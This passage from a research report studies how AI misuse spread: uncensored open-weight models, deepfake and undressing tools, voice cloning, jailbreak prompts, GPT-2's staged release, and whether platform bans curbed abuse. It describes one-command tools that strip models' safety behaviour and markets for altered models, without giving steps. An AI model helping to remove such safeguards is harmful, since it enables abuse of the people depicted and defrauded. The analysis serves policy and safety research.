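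10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that the people who alter models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts had altered a model, and 61% of them had published just one. Repackaging mainly means compressing a model so that it runs on a home computer. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest takes requests from the public. Members of MrDeepFakes seldom made a new faceset when a stranger asked, but compressing a model is largely automatic, so requests take little effort to fill.

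In November 2025, a new free tool let users alter a model with a single command. Hobbyists went from publishing about 89 altered models a month to about 338 in the following months. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report republished by WYSU, says the process can take just a few minutes on a cheap laptop.

10a Labs also counted new programs on GitHub that run on altered models or recommend them. These rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the increase began months before the new tool existed. 10a Labs links the increase to a service that makes compressed models very easy to install, and 43% of the programs mention that service. Better open models may have contributed too, but the timing suggests that easier installation mattered more to people building programs than a larger choice of models.

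Companies have joined in. One commissioned an altered model from a well-known hobbyist and sells access to it. Volunteers have made 73 copies of that model.

### Entertainment, fiction and crime

Evidence of what people do with these tools comes mostly from how the tools are labeled. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the altered models they found and counted 3,446 that mentioned erotic or other adult role-play, but only 413 that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Of 52 websites that used such models, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues class adult role-play as a malicious service, though much of it is presumably lawful fiction.

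The two studies of programs on GitHub disagree about how many are malicious:

| Study | Programs | Classed as malicious | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 229 | 14 (6%), all for adult role-play or stories | Two security professionals read the project pages |
| 10a Labs | 1,643 | 411 (25%) | One AI classifier, with no human check |

10a Labs' definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe almost anything built on an altered model. 10a Labs' sample is newer and larger, and it includes programs openly advertised for writing malware, so the true share of malicious programs may have risen. But few of the programs seem popular, with about 11,600 stars in total, or an average of seven each.

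Similar doubts apply to the ready-made chatbots on prompt-sharing websites. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues identified 198 malicious ones on two sites. On the site that published usage figures, the malicious chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. But the researchers counted a chatbot as malicious if its page suggested bad intentions and it gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three attempts. They found suspicious pages with software that detects adult content, so the total may include chatbots that visitors used only for crude jokes or erotic stories.

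The altered models were a minor topic on criminal forums. In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 about such models. Most of the 32 advertised services. In the rest, skilled members explained how to build a free substitute for tools like WormGPT.

NPR mentions individual reports of worse uses, which it calls anecdotal. In one, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an unrestricted model to research explosives. In another, a forum user who wanted help with scam calls was pointed to the new tool.

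The evidence shows that very large numbers of people use unrestricted chatbots, and that much of that use is for entertainment and fiction. It does not yet show mass misuse. Fraud is especially hard to count because an email asking someone to pay an invoice looks innocent, and an ordinary chatbot will often write one without a jailbreak.

### What a maker can repair

OpenAI could weaken hundreds of jailbreaks with one update because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. It could also end three criminal services by retiring two models, even if it retired them for other reasons. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't update or retire the copies other people have downloaded.

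Criminal sellers have nevertheless kept building on commercial chatbots that may stop working at any time, probably in part because those chatbots give better results. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, though these open models are often too big for a home computer. About 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion parameters. They fit on ordinary laptops and graphics cards but are far smaller than the leading models. Someone who wants working malware is more likely to notice the difference in quality than someone who wants sexual fiction. As small models improve, sellers will have less reason to put up with interruptions to commercial chatbots.

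The developer of the one-command tool sees the lack of control as a benefit. He told NPR that AI models are tools, and that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. If only the powerful had unrestricted models, he argued, they would stay in power forever. Unrestricted models do have legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of attacks, but researchers and police forces can alter a model themselves and don't need a version that anyone can make in minutes. The developer is also preparing for the possibility that sites such as Hugging Face will remove altered models, and wants the tool to stay available if they do. Anyone who has it can make a new altered copy of an ordinary open model.

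## What predicted how long the step from paper to mass misuse took?

Face swapping and undressing software each took nearly four years to go from a published method to mass misuse, but the delays came at different points. Hobbyists turned working face-swap code into a Windows program within weeks, but activity on the main site did not rise sharply until three years later. No one released undressing software until more than two and a half years after the method was published, and misuse then spread within about a year. Image personalisation took 27 months at most. Nobody has yet published counts that would establish mass misuse of voice cloning or jailbreak kits.

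### Dating the stages

In the table, brackets show the number of calendar months since the previous stage. A question mark means the date is uncertain or depends on what one counts. Code counts only once it could do the job itself. The public code released with the papers behind face swapping and undressing doesn't count, because it was for general image translation and somebody still had to adapt and train it.

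| Stage | Face swap | Undressing | Image personalisation | Voice cloning | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Method published | March 2017 | November 2016 | September 2022? | June 2018 | November 2022 (ChatGPT's release, not a paper) |
| 2. Working code or weights | December 2017 (+9) | June 2019? (+31) | September 2022 (+0) | June 2019 (+12) | Not needed |
| 3. Usable without coding | January 2018 (+1) | June 2019? (+0) | Late 2022? (+1 to 3) | June 2019 (+0) | December 2022 (+1) |
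| 4. Hosted service | 2019? (+12 to 23) | July 2019 (+1) | By 2024? | January 2023? (+43) | November 2022 (ChatGPT itself) |
| 5. Mass misuse | Early 2021? (+13 to 24) | July 2020? (+12) | By December 2024? | Not shown | Not shown |
| Total lag in months | About 46 | About 44 | 27 at most | Unknown | Unknown |

For face swapping, the count starts in March 2017, when NVIDIA's researchers posted their paper on image translation. The first copy of the face-swap code reached GitHub nine months later. FakeApp appeared only 24 days after that, which the table rounds to a month. The last two dates are much less certain. By 2019, phone apps such as Zao would swap a face for anyone, but Mehta and colleagues, in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, point out that such apps had limited uses and existed for entertainment. Han and colleagues date the take-off of MrDeepFakes to 2021, and January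 2021 is 36 months after FakeApp. That gives

lag = 9 + 1 + 36 = 46 months

A lower threshold for mass misuse would make the lag shorter. In 2019 Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic, and more than 134 million views on the four leading sites for deepfake pornography. If that was already mass misuse, the lag was about two and a half years.

The end date for undressing is just as flexible. The lag is measured to July 2020, when researchers counted the pictures that the Telegram bot's users had shared. Measuring to June 2019, based on DeepNude's users, would shorten it to 31 months, and measuring to September 2023, based on visitors to nudify websites, would lengthen it to 82. DeepNude's launch date is also uncertain, probably because an early version was online before the public release. CNN's *A terrifying app for making any woman appear naked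 was killed off* (2019) puts the launch a few days before the first press report, while *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) puts it several months earlier.

For image personalisation, the lag is measured from DreamBooth, which Kamachee and colleagues date to September 2022. Starting from the 2021 paper behind Stable Diffusion would add at least nine months. The end date is when researchers finished counting celebrity models on Civitai, so the true lag was probably shorter. For voice cloning, the hosted service is ElevenLabs rather than 15.ai, which had been online since March 2020 but only let users choose from a list of characters.

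### Where the time went

The slowest stage varied between technologies. The step from paper to mass misuse took 44 months for undressing, and 31 of those passed before someone applied a general method to that purpose. Face swapping took 46 months, 36 of them after anyone with a suitable Windows computer could run the software. For voice cloning, a free program with a graphical interface was available for 43 months before a good cloner on a website led to a public scandal.

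The first program that people could use without coding was the hobbyists' most visible contribution and took the least time. It appeared in the same month as the working code for undressing and voice cloning, within a month of it for face swapping, and probably within three months for personalisation. Discouraging people from writing an interface could therefore have delayed misuse by only a few weeks. But packaging didn't end with the first program. Volunteers spent years writing guides, answering questions and preparing face data, and a single date can't represent that work.

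The slow growth of face swapping is still puzzling. Timmerman and colleagues counted an average of 724.5 posts a month on the MrDeepFakes forum between January 2020 and August 2021, with monthly totals between 550 and 953. That average was about 9.5% of the activity on r/deepfakes at its peak in January 2018. But Han and colleagues found that uploads, paid requests and searches for sexual deepfakes all rose from 2021, and that public requests for videos more than tripled.

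These findings are compatible, because people can watch and order more videos without talking more about software. Han and colleagues also mention that the site adopted a design that prioritized watching videos. So the growth may have come more from viewers and customers than from new makers, which would fit the fact that a small number of accounts uploaded most of the videos. Nobody has established why the growth began in 2021.

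### Testing the predictors

The table compares the cases on five of the candidate explanations.

| Predictor | Face swap | Undressing | Image personalisation | Voice cloning | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material needed on each victim | Hundreds of pictures or more | One photograph | About 3 to 20 pictures | Five seconds to a minute of speech | None |
| Hardware at first | NVIDIA graphics card | Home computer, then a phone within weeks | Good graphics card | Home computer | Anything with a browser |
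| Help users needed | A lot | Almost none | Some, but less with ready-made adapters | Some | A prompt to paste |
| Earlier demand | Fakes made by hand | Fakes made by hand | Fakes made by hand | Impressions and impostor calls | Answers that ChatGPT refused to give |
| Early income for suppliers | Very little | Sales from the first week | Almost none for uploaders | Subscriptions from 2023 | Some subscriptions from April 2023 |

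The public release of code and weights did not predict the timing well. Anyone could download pix2pix for 31 months before DeepNude came out, and Grok's users mass-produced sexualised images with a model that xAI never made available to download. Open weights did allow people to alter a model, as the comparison of DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion suggests, but a company could also bring a method to millions of people without releasing the code or weights.

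The amount of material needed on each victim predicted the delay better, at least for images. Undressing, which needed one photograph, reached mass misuse about 13 months after the first program usable without coding. Counted the same way, personalisation took at most 26 months with a handful of pictures, and face swapping took 36 with hundreds or thousands. Voice cloning doesn't fit this pattern. Jemine's program needed little speech from each person, but its output was noisy. Needing little material seems to speed up misuse only once the output is good enough for what the abuser wants.

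Hardware requirements fell at about the same time as the other barriers. A hosted service removes the need for a graphics card, installation and most of the skill at once, so its success doesn't show which of these had been holding people back.

Demand existed beforehand in every case. Kamachee and colleagues note, for example, that skilled Photoshop users were already combining one person's face with another's body. But demand is easy to find in hindsight, since almost any tool that became popular will turn out to have met an existing wish. The useful test is whether tools without much demand stayed unused.

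People began making money from these tools at different times. Paid requests were rare on r/deepfakes, while DeepNude was on sale from its first public week and had imitators within a month. That fits with the faster spread of undressing tools. But people uploaded tens of thousands of celebrity models to Civitai while earning practically nothing, so volunteers will evidently make and share files for free. Running servers for strangers costs money, so income probably matters most at the hosted stage.

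### Skill and help

FakeApp was supposed to let anyone swap faces, but nearly two years later, experts cited by Fortune (2019) said good results still took skill and experience. Mehta and colleagues tested what novices could do. They recruited people through a university mailing list. Some had taken only introductory computing courses, others had studied machine learning, and some had training in visual effects. Each participant received about three hours of footage of a researcher called Kevin and a six-second clip of someone else speaking a sentence, and had two hours to make a video of Kevin saying it.

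In the first session, participants had to find their own tools, and 51.3% produced neither a fake voice nor a fake video. In the second, the researchers supplied tutorials and two free programs that ran on Google's computers. The share who produced neither fell to 10.4%, and the share who completed the whole task rose from under a quarter to well over half.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that finding the right tool was the main obstacle, followed by getting it to work. Their record of requests for help suggests the opposite order. Of 28 requests in the first session, half were about errors in a program and four were about finding one. The two obstacles are hard to separate, because someone who picks an unsuitable program will spend a long time fixing it.

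The improvement between the sessions probably overstates what the tools contributed. The researchers invited the same people back, so the 29 who returned had practised, and the ten who did not return may have been the least successful or the least interested. In both sessions, a researcher also advised anyone stuck for more than ten minutes. An abuser working alone would have had to get that advice from a forum, so the results are better evidence of what novices can do with help than of what they can do alone.

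The fake voices were much weaker than the pictures. Examiners who watched the second session's videos without sound found no visible distortion, but the voices sounded only vaguely like Kevin. In the first session, none of the voices sounded similar to his. Nine of the 13 people who made a fake voice in that session had found and used, on their own, the free program that the researchers later supplied. So the program was easy enough to find and run, but it didn't imitate people well, which helps explain why voice cloning stayed at that stage for so long.

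*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a study of reported cases, also supports the importance of ease. Most of the misuse it covers involved easily accessible tools and required minimal technical expertise. However, the study leaves out misuse that nobody noticed, and skilled offenders are presumably harder to notice.

### Did press coverage bring users?

Some members of MrDeepFakes thought journalists had built their community. One wrote that "it was BECAUSE of the media 100.000 people tuned in", and members also suggested a publicity campaign on the big social networks. Others resented reporters for getting them banned.

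The number is close to r/deepfakes' final subscriber count, and the forum did grow fastest after the press noticed it. But the man who gave the number was arguing for more publicity, and he could not have known how many subscribers came from news stories and how many from links on Reddit.

DeepNude comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its makers said in a statement published by Fox News that they had expected "a few sales every month". Motherboard published its article on 26 June 2019, and within hours "unexpected traffic" had taken the server down, according to CNN. CNN's own reporter visited the site that afternoon and tried the free preview.

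The comparison has two weaknesses. The public version had come out just three days before the article, so some of those visitors might have come anyway. The makers also had a reason to appear surprised. Even so, little else could have brought down the server that afternoon, and the crash is the best evidence that press coverage speeds up misuse.

Coverage also helped to shut down DeepNude and r/deepfakes. DeepNude's makers withdrew it the day after the article, and Reddit banned r/deepfakes two weeks after Motherboard's second story. By then, many more people knew that such software existed and could look for a copy. Reporters may well have been right to publish, because victims and legislators needed to know too, but a tool's name and a description of what it does are enough to send readers looking for it.

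### GPT-2 and other fears that came true slowly or not at all

GPT-2 had at least as much publicity as most of these tools, and no wave of misuse followed. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It released four sizes in stages, from 124 million parameters to about 1.5 billion, finishing in November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals left time to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next. In August, OpenAI said it might still change its release plan if people used the second-largest model maliciously.

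In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academics in the field to the decision as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted attention. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "all the fanfare". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, answered that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and had to start producing some.

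Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version before OpenAI had released its largest one. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same, which would make withholding the model pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed one of the students for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). The student compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws. The replication proved that two students of the subject could rebuild the model, but not that an ordinary spammer could or would take the trouble.

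In November, OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and fraudulent emails, but no code, instructions or actual cases. In its report on the process, OpenAI attributed the talk of misuse to media attention. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did show that the model could be adapted for harm, by fine-tuning it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. People also found its text fairly believable, rating the largest version 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest 6.72.

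OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. It also published the announcement on the day it released the largest model, so the announcement doesn't cover what people did with that model afterwards. But weaker versions had been public for months, and one nearly as credible since August. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but it probably isn't the main reason for the lack of misuse, because anyone can write a fake review in a minute, whereas few people can draw a convincing nude. In 2019 a language model saved an individual very little effort, and OpenAI expected more misuse once the output became more reliable.

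Research on cybercrime points to the same explanation. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied how criminals had adopted generative AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found a lot of interest but little disruption. Beginners gained little from AI coding assistants because they already had ready-made scripts and valued other hackers' company as much as their instruction. Skilled people used AI mainly for ordinary programming chores. The greatest change came in work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams. They also found encouraging signs that companies' safeguards were having an effect.

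*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) helps date this delay. The study examined fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread and divided the fraud trade into six stages. Posts about acquiring skills and techniques mentioned AI even before ChatGPT's release. In the execution and extraction stages, AI first came up 18 and 27 months after the release, and it featured in only eight of more than 1,000 events. People don't always mention the software they use, so actual use may have started earlier. But if chatbots had quickly become central to carrying out fraud, people would surely have mentioned them more often.

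These cases suggest that how much a new tool adds to what unskilled people could already do is a more useful predictor than demand alone. Before 2017, such people could hardly make a fake pornographic video of an actress, but they could already write a nasty comment or run a borrowed hacking script. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) makes a related point about research methods: studies that predict misuse from what tools can do need to be checked against how people use them, because social conditions influence whether anyone takes up a capability.

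### Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

The argument over GPT-2 was also about publication norms, the customs researchers follow when deciding what to release. People on both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw and publish it after a short delay. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this custom suits software because of features that AI often lacks. A software maker can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and most users get it through an automatic update.

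They propose asking how much a publication helps each side. An attacker gains little if he would have made the discovery himself or heard about it from other attackers. He also gains little if he can't understand or apply it. The people whom publication helps most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Their diagram of this can be put as a formula. For a person of capability c, let a(c) be the chance that he could apply the published knowledge, and d(c) the chance that he would have discovered it anyway. If everyone able to discover it could also apply it, the chance that publication makes the difference is

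a(c) − d(c)

Both terms are close to zero for someone with no technical ability, and both may be close to one for a leading researcher. The difference between them is largest for people such as the Reddit user "deepfakes", who could write a working program with free libraries but apparently took the idea from NVIDIA.

What researchers release also changes who is in the zone. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that an original insight matters most to very capable people, code to less capable people, and trained weights to those who can't afford to train a model. Easy tools extend the zone to nearly everyone, and outsiders rather than the researchers made those tools in all the cases here except ElevenLabs and ChatGPT. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this, warning that a paper without practical tools will often prompt further work that makes the method easier to apply.

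Defenders gain from publication only if a workable defence exists and they can spread it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a 2019 telephone call in which criminals apparently imitated a chief executive's voice. The criminals exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can fix with an update. Detection may not help either, because checking every call would be expensive, invade privacy and flag many innocent conversations.

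How much publication helps defenders varies widely between these cases. A published jailbreak prompt is similar to a software flaw, because the chatbot's maker can respond with an update. Publishing it may therefore help the defence, at least for chatbots that stay on a company's servers. Fake nudes are at the other extreme. Exposing them as fake doesn't undo the harm, so research on detection offers victims little protection and the balance favours the abuser.

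Researchers often justify publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is also a good answer to the face-swap developers who said that someone else would do their work if they didn't.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They say this conclusion considers only security, not the other benefits of open science. Researchers can also weigh only the misuse they can foresee, and the two papers that mattered most here didn't look dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest considering whole strands of research and not just single papers, but image translation as a whole would probably have looked harmless too.

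Later writers have paid more attention to comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much risk a model with open weights adds to what people could already do with closed models, ordinary software or a web search. Their method is to describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of added risk and how easily new defences could meet it, then state the remaining uncertainty. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

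Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples. They judged the added risk considerable for intimate images, because people without skill could use a fine-tuned model of a specific person far more easily than Photoshop. That judgement has held up well. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had used other tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. But that judgement dates from February 2024, and AI models have become far better at finding flaws since then. The availability of alternatives also explains why GPT-2 caused so little trouble.

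*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance between offence and defence unclear and often contentious, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how to steer it towards safety among the unanswered questions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined how researchers handled the risk of misuse in papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but they reported a countermeasure in only 15%. They offered general advice on defence in another 18%. In 43%, they didn't release their code, though they didn't say that security was the reason.

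### How much can so few cases settle?

Only three of the five cases have a measured lag, and there are eight predictors. Suppose each predictor is a number x and the lag is a weighted sum of them:

lag = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

This equation has nine unknown weights, and three lags can determine at most three of them. Countless combinations of weights would fit the data perfectly, and for any one predictor, some of those combinations give it no effect.

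All three completed cases had earlier demand and a program that people could use without coding. The link with the program is partly a matter of definition, since mass misuse involves people without technical skill, who could hardly have started before such a program or service existed. The slow cases suggest that demand is a better predictor when existing alternatives are considered too. Public code and press attention can't be enough by themselves, since GPT-2 had both. A place to get help was important for face swapping, but undressing spread faster with hardly any help. Forums seem to make up for difficult software, so a busy forum may mean that a method is still too hard for most people.

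Several predictors changed together, so further reading about these events cannot separate their effects. Hosted services removed the need for hardware, installation and skill all at once, while the models behind them were improving and required less material on each victim. DeepNude's public release came three days before its first press coverage.

A better study would take every generative method published with code in one year, rather than only those involved in scandals, record its features before anyone knew how it would be used, and follow them all, including the ones nobody misused. It would also need figures on ordinary use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in a public database covering March 2017 to September 2025, but no official body measures incidents relative to the amount of use. A rise in incidents could therefore mean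 that the tools became more dangerous, more people used them, or reporters paid more attention.

Experiments could separate the effects of skill, help and material. Mehta and colleagues' design would work for this with a consenting target and new participants in each group. The groups would differ in whether they had a tutorial and whether they had one photograph or a hundred. Anyone could study the effect of press coverage without an experiment if companies that run hosted services published their daily sign-up figures, by comparing those figures with the dates of the news stories.

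## Did removing communities, websites and code repositories reduce misuse?

After Reddit closed r/deepfakes in February 2018, the forum's main successor was much less active than the original for at least three years. After MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025, activity rose on three other sites. These changes don't show whether the closures reduced misuse, because the software was improving throughout and nobody knows how the forums would have developed if they had stayed open. Between the two closures, GitHub removed several programs and Google restricted the use of its free computing service, but no one has measured whether people made fewer fakes as a result.

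The usual objection to closures is displacement, meaning that the activity moves elsewhere. A closure can still reduce harm if enough people don't follow, but it can increase harm if the new place is worse than the old one.

### The Reddit ban

In the week before Reddit's ban, Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter all announced bans on these videos, according to Vice, so nobody can separate Reddit's effect from theirs. Reddit's users had mostly posted links to files on other sites, and some expected this to protect the forum. Closing the forum ended the discussion there and removed the lists of links, but it didn't delete the videos stored elsewhere. Gfycat had started deleting its copies in January, but Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* found well-known fakes of several celebrities still at their original addresses.

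MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the ban. In 2020 and 2021, its forum had less than a tenth of the monthly activity that r/deepfakes had in January 2018. It also had fewer active members. Timmerman and colleagues found posts from almost 4,000 accounts over three and a half years, while the incomplete Reddit archive has posts from about 1,500 accounts over less than two months. In August 2018, after another deepfake site had closed, one member wrote that "the community lost a lot of its members" and doubted that it would survive another blow.

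These figures may mean that the ban delayed the community's growth by years. Han and colleagues also found little engagement with MrDeepFakes before 2021. But January 2018 is a poor baseline, because FakeApp had just come out and the press was writing about it. Many of the people posting that month were presumably trying the program for the first time, and some would have lost interest even without a ban. The figures could also understate the ban's effect, since r/deepfakes was growing fastest in the days before it closed and might have become much larger. No comparable forum stayed open to show what would have happened without a ban. The ban didn't prevent the community from growing eventually, and by July 2024 MrDeepFakes was among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world.

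Timmerman and colleagues, by contrast, call Reddit's ban a "cautionary tale" and warn that blanket bans on discussion may amplify the uses a platform wants to stop. Reddit removed the technical help and the pornography together, so the community rebuilt both on a pornography site. People who wanted to learn face swapping for film work then had to do so next to a market for sexual fakes. By August 2021, members were posting about ten times as many paid requests a month as they had on Reddit.

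The market did grow, but it is less clear that the ban caused the growth. Before the ban, r/deepfakes already mixed help with pornography, and many members had asked for fakes of particular people. Reddit also initially left open several forums for non-sexual fakes, including r/SFWdeepfakes, so people with harmless projects had somewhere else to go. Timmerman and colleagues leave open why so many of them still preferred MrDeepFakes. Fear of further bans may be part of the reason, because one member predicted that a chat server for deepfakes would be banned "even if it's SFW". The experts had also gone to MrDeepFakes, and beginners tend to go where someone can answer their questions. Paid requests grew over three and a half years, but fakes also became better and more widely known in that time, which would have brought in customers on any site.

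Both readings could be right. The ban may have left a smaller community of members who were more committed and more willing to pay. Whether that was better for the women in the videos depends on how many videos the members made and how many people watched them, and the number of posts is a poor measure of either.

### Why posts are a poor measure of harm

Most posts on MrDeepFakes were about technical problems. A clear new guide could therefore reduce the number of posts, because fewer people would need to ask for help, while increasing the number of videos. Much of the trade also took place in private. In Timmerman and colleagues' data, threads in the paid requests section averaged 1.8 replies but 442.5 views, and a typical reply asked the buyer to send a private message.

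Posts also don't show the size of the audience. The median video on MrDeepFakes had 14,300 views, according to Han and colleagues. More than 40% of the people depicted appeared in only one video, but one video may be enough to seriously damage someone's life.

The two studies of the site together show that posting can stay fairly steady while the number of videos grows. Timmerman and colleagues counted about 26,100 posts up to August 2021, including those that opened threads. Han and colleagues counted 43,350 in the autumn of 2023. The difference is about 17,200 posts in roughly 26 months, or some 660 a month, slightly below the average of about 725 in the previous 20 months. Uploads and paid requests grew rapidly in the same period, so anyone tracking only posts would have missed the growth. The figure of 660 is rough because the researchers collected their data in different ways and members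 may have deleted posts between the two counts.

A better test of the Reddit ban would compare how many people appeared in new fakes, and how many views those fakes received, before and after the ban. Nobody seems to have collected those figures for 2018.

### Removing code from GitHub

GitHub's first restriction, in 2018, made the Faceswap code available only to logged-in users, and GitHub seems to have lifted this limit during 2019, according to Gorwa and Veale. Anyone could open an account, so the login requirement probably kept out few people who could run the code.

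DeepNude, a program that makes fake nudes, was a harder case for GitHub's rules, which then prohibited pornographic content. Gorwa and Veale think the rule was difficult to apply to a tool that can produce such content, rather than to the content itself. GitHub removed the copies anyway after users complained, on 9 July 2019 according to the networking company Cisco. The undressing bot on Telegram, which probably ran on an open-source version of DeepNude, started two days later.

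That timing shows the limits of removing code after people have begun to copy it. The bot's operator presumably had what he needed before 9 July. The version on GitHub also lacked the original's simple interface, so it was mainly useful to programmers, the people best able to find another copy. The Daily Dot reported that the apps continued to spread through other channels. The removal may have stopped some curious programmers from finding the code in the following months, but GitHub did not keep similar code off the site, where several DeepNude imitations were available in the autumn of 2023.

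GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed a more specific rule, which would ban projects that are designed for making NCII or disinformation, or that encourage or suggest such use "in any way". GitHub compared this to its malware policy, under which it removes actively harmful projects but keeps code that security researchers can learn from. One developer asked in the GitHub discussion whether the rule would also cover Stable Diffusion and the popular programs for running it. GitHub had said that it would distinguish harmful tools from those with general uses. That is reasonable, since a ban on every program capable of making a sexual fake would cover most image generators. But the distinction then depends heavily on how a project describes itself, which a developer can change in a few minutes.

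GitHub disabled the repository for DeepFaceLab in August 2024, Han and colleagues report. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, celebrated the removal in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* and credited both the new rule and its own campaign. But the program's page is public again, with a notice that its owner archived it on 13 November 2024, so GitHub had apparently restored it within about three months. MrDeepFakes members had also linked to 13 forks of the program by 2023, so the code wasn't hard to find even while the original repository was disabled.

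The repository's page no longer links to MrDeepFakes and lists only a Discord server for user discussion. Archiving a repository freezes its contents, so someone must have removed the links before MrDeepFakes closed. Removing them may have done more good than hiding the code, because popular YouTube tutorials had led people to that page. Without the links, a film student could learn the program without being directed to a pornography forum. No one has counted how many newcomers reached MrDeepFakes before and after the links were removed.

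### Google's limits on free computing

Google's 2022 restriction affected computing power, which is harder to copy than code. It applied only to the free version of Colab, according to The Decoder, so people who paid could apparently carry on. eMarketer's *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI, bans training models in lab* reported that people who tried to run the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab got a warning that they might lose access, while Faceswap, a similar program, still ran normally. Google would not explain how it detected abuse because it didn't want to help people avoid detection.

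The restriction therefore depended on which program someone used. It could stop someone making a harmless comedy clip with DeepFaceLab while missing someone making pornography with Faceswap. MrDeepFakes members preferred DeepFaceLab, so the restriction affected many of the people Google presumably had in mind, but it also affected everyone else who used the program.

Members found ways around the restriction within about a month, but switching to another supplier was inconvenient. Han and colleagues counted 92 links to Colab on the forum, compared with 26 to the next most popular cloud service and 10 to Amazon's. Members had written fewer instructions for the alternatives, so a beginner who switched lost the free computing and some of the help. That supports the researchers' view that such limits put off people with little money or skill. A seller who charged $87.50 for a video could more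 easily afford computing.

This is still an inference from what members wrote. Han and colleagues had data on uploads over time, but they don't report testing for a change after May 2022. Such a test would have been hard to interpret, because uploads were already rising and a slower rise would be easy to miss.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. A week later, MrDeepFakes shut down and blamed the permanent loss of a "critical service provider". Journalists in several countries had been investigating who ran the site. Nobody has established whether the Act, the journalists or something else led the provider to withdraw.

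In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined what happened next on three other sites. They treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two happened a week apart and weekly figures can't separate their effects. Two of the sites are large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. The third is 4chan's "Adult Requests" board. They read a sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads on that board and found that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as wives, coworkers and classmates.

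The study covers 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, and 23 of those weeks came after the event. A simple comparison of before and after could be misleading, because a whole site may become busier for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected series that estimates what would have happened without the event. Their unaffected series were other pornographic categories on the same site. If Y₁ₜ, Y₂ₜ and so on are the numbers of posts in those categories in week t, then

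estimate for week t = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + w_J Y_Jₜ

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The method sets them so that the mix follows the deepfake category as closely as possible before the event, then uses the same weights to continue the mix through the following weeks. The estimated effect in each week is the actual number of posts minus the mix.

Some difference would appear even if the event had no effect, because no mix predicts perfectly. To judge how large a difference is unusual, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a placebo test. They pretended that the event had affected each of the other categories in turn, built a mix for it, and calculated

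R = average squared difference after the event ÷ average squared difference before it

A large R means a series followed its mix closely and then diverged from it. If the deepfake category has the largest R of N categories, then p = 1/N, the chance it would do so if all categories were equally likely to rank first.

| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly difference | Rank of R | p |
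|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
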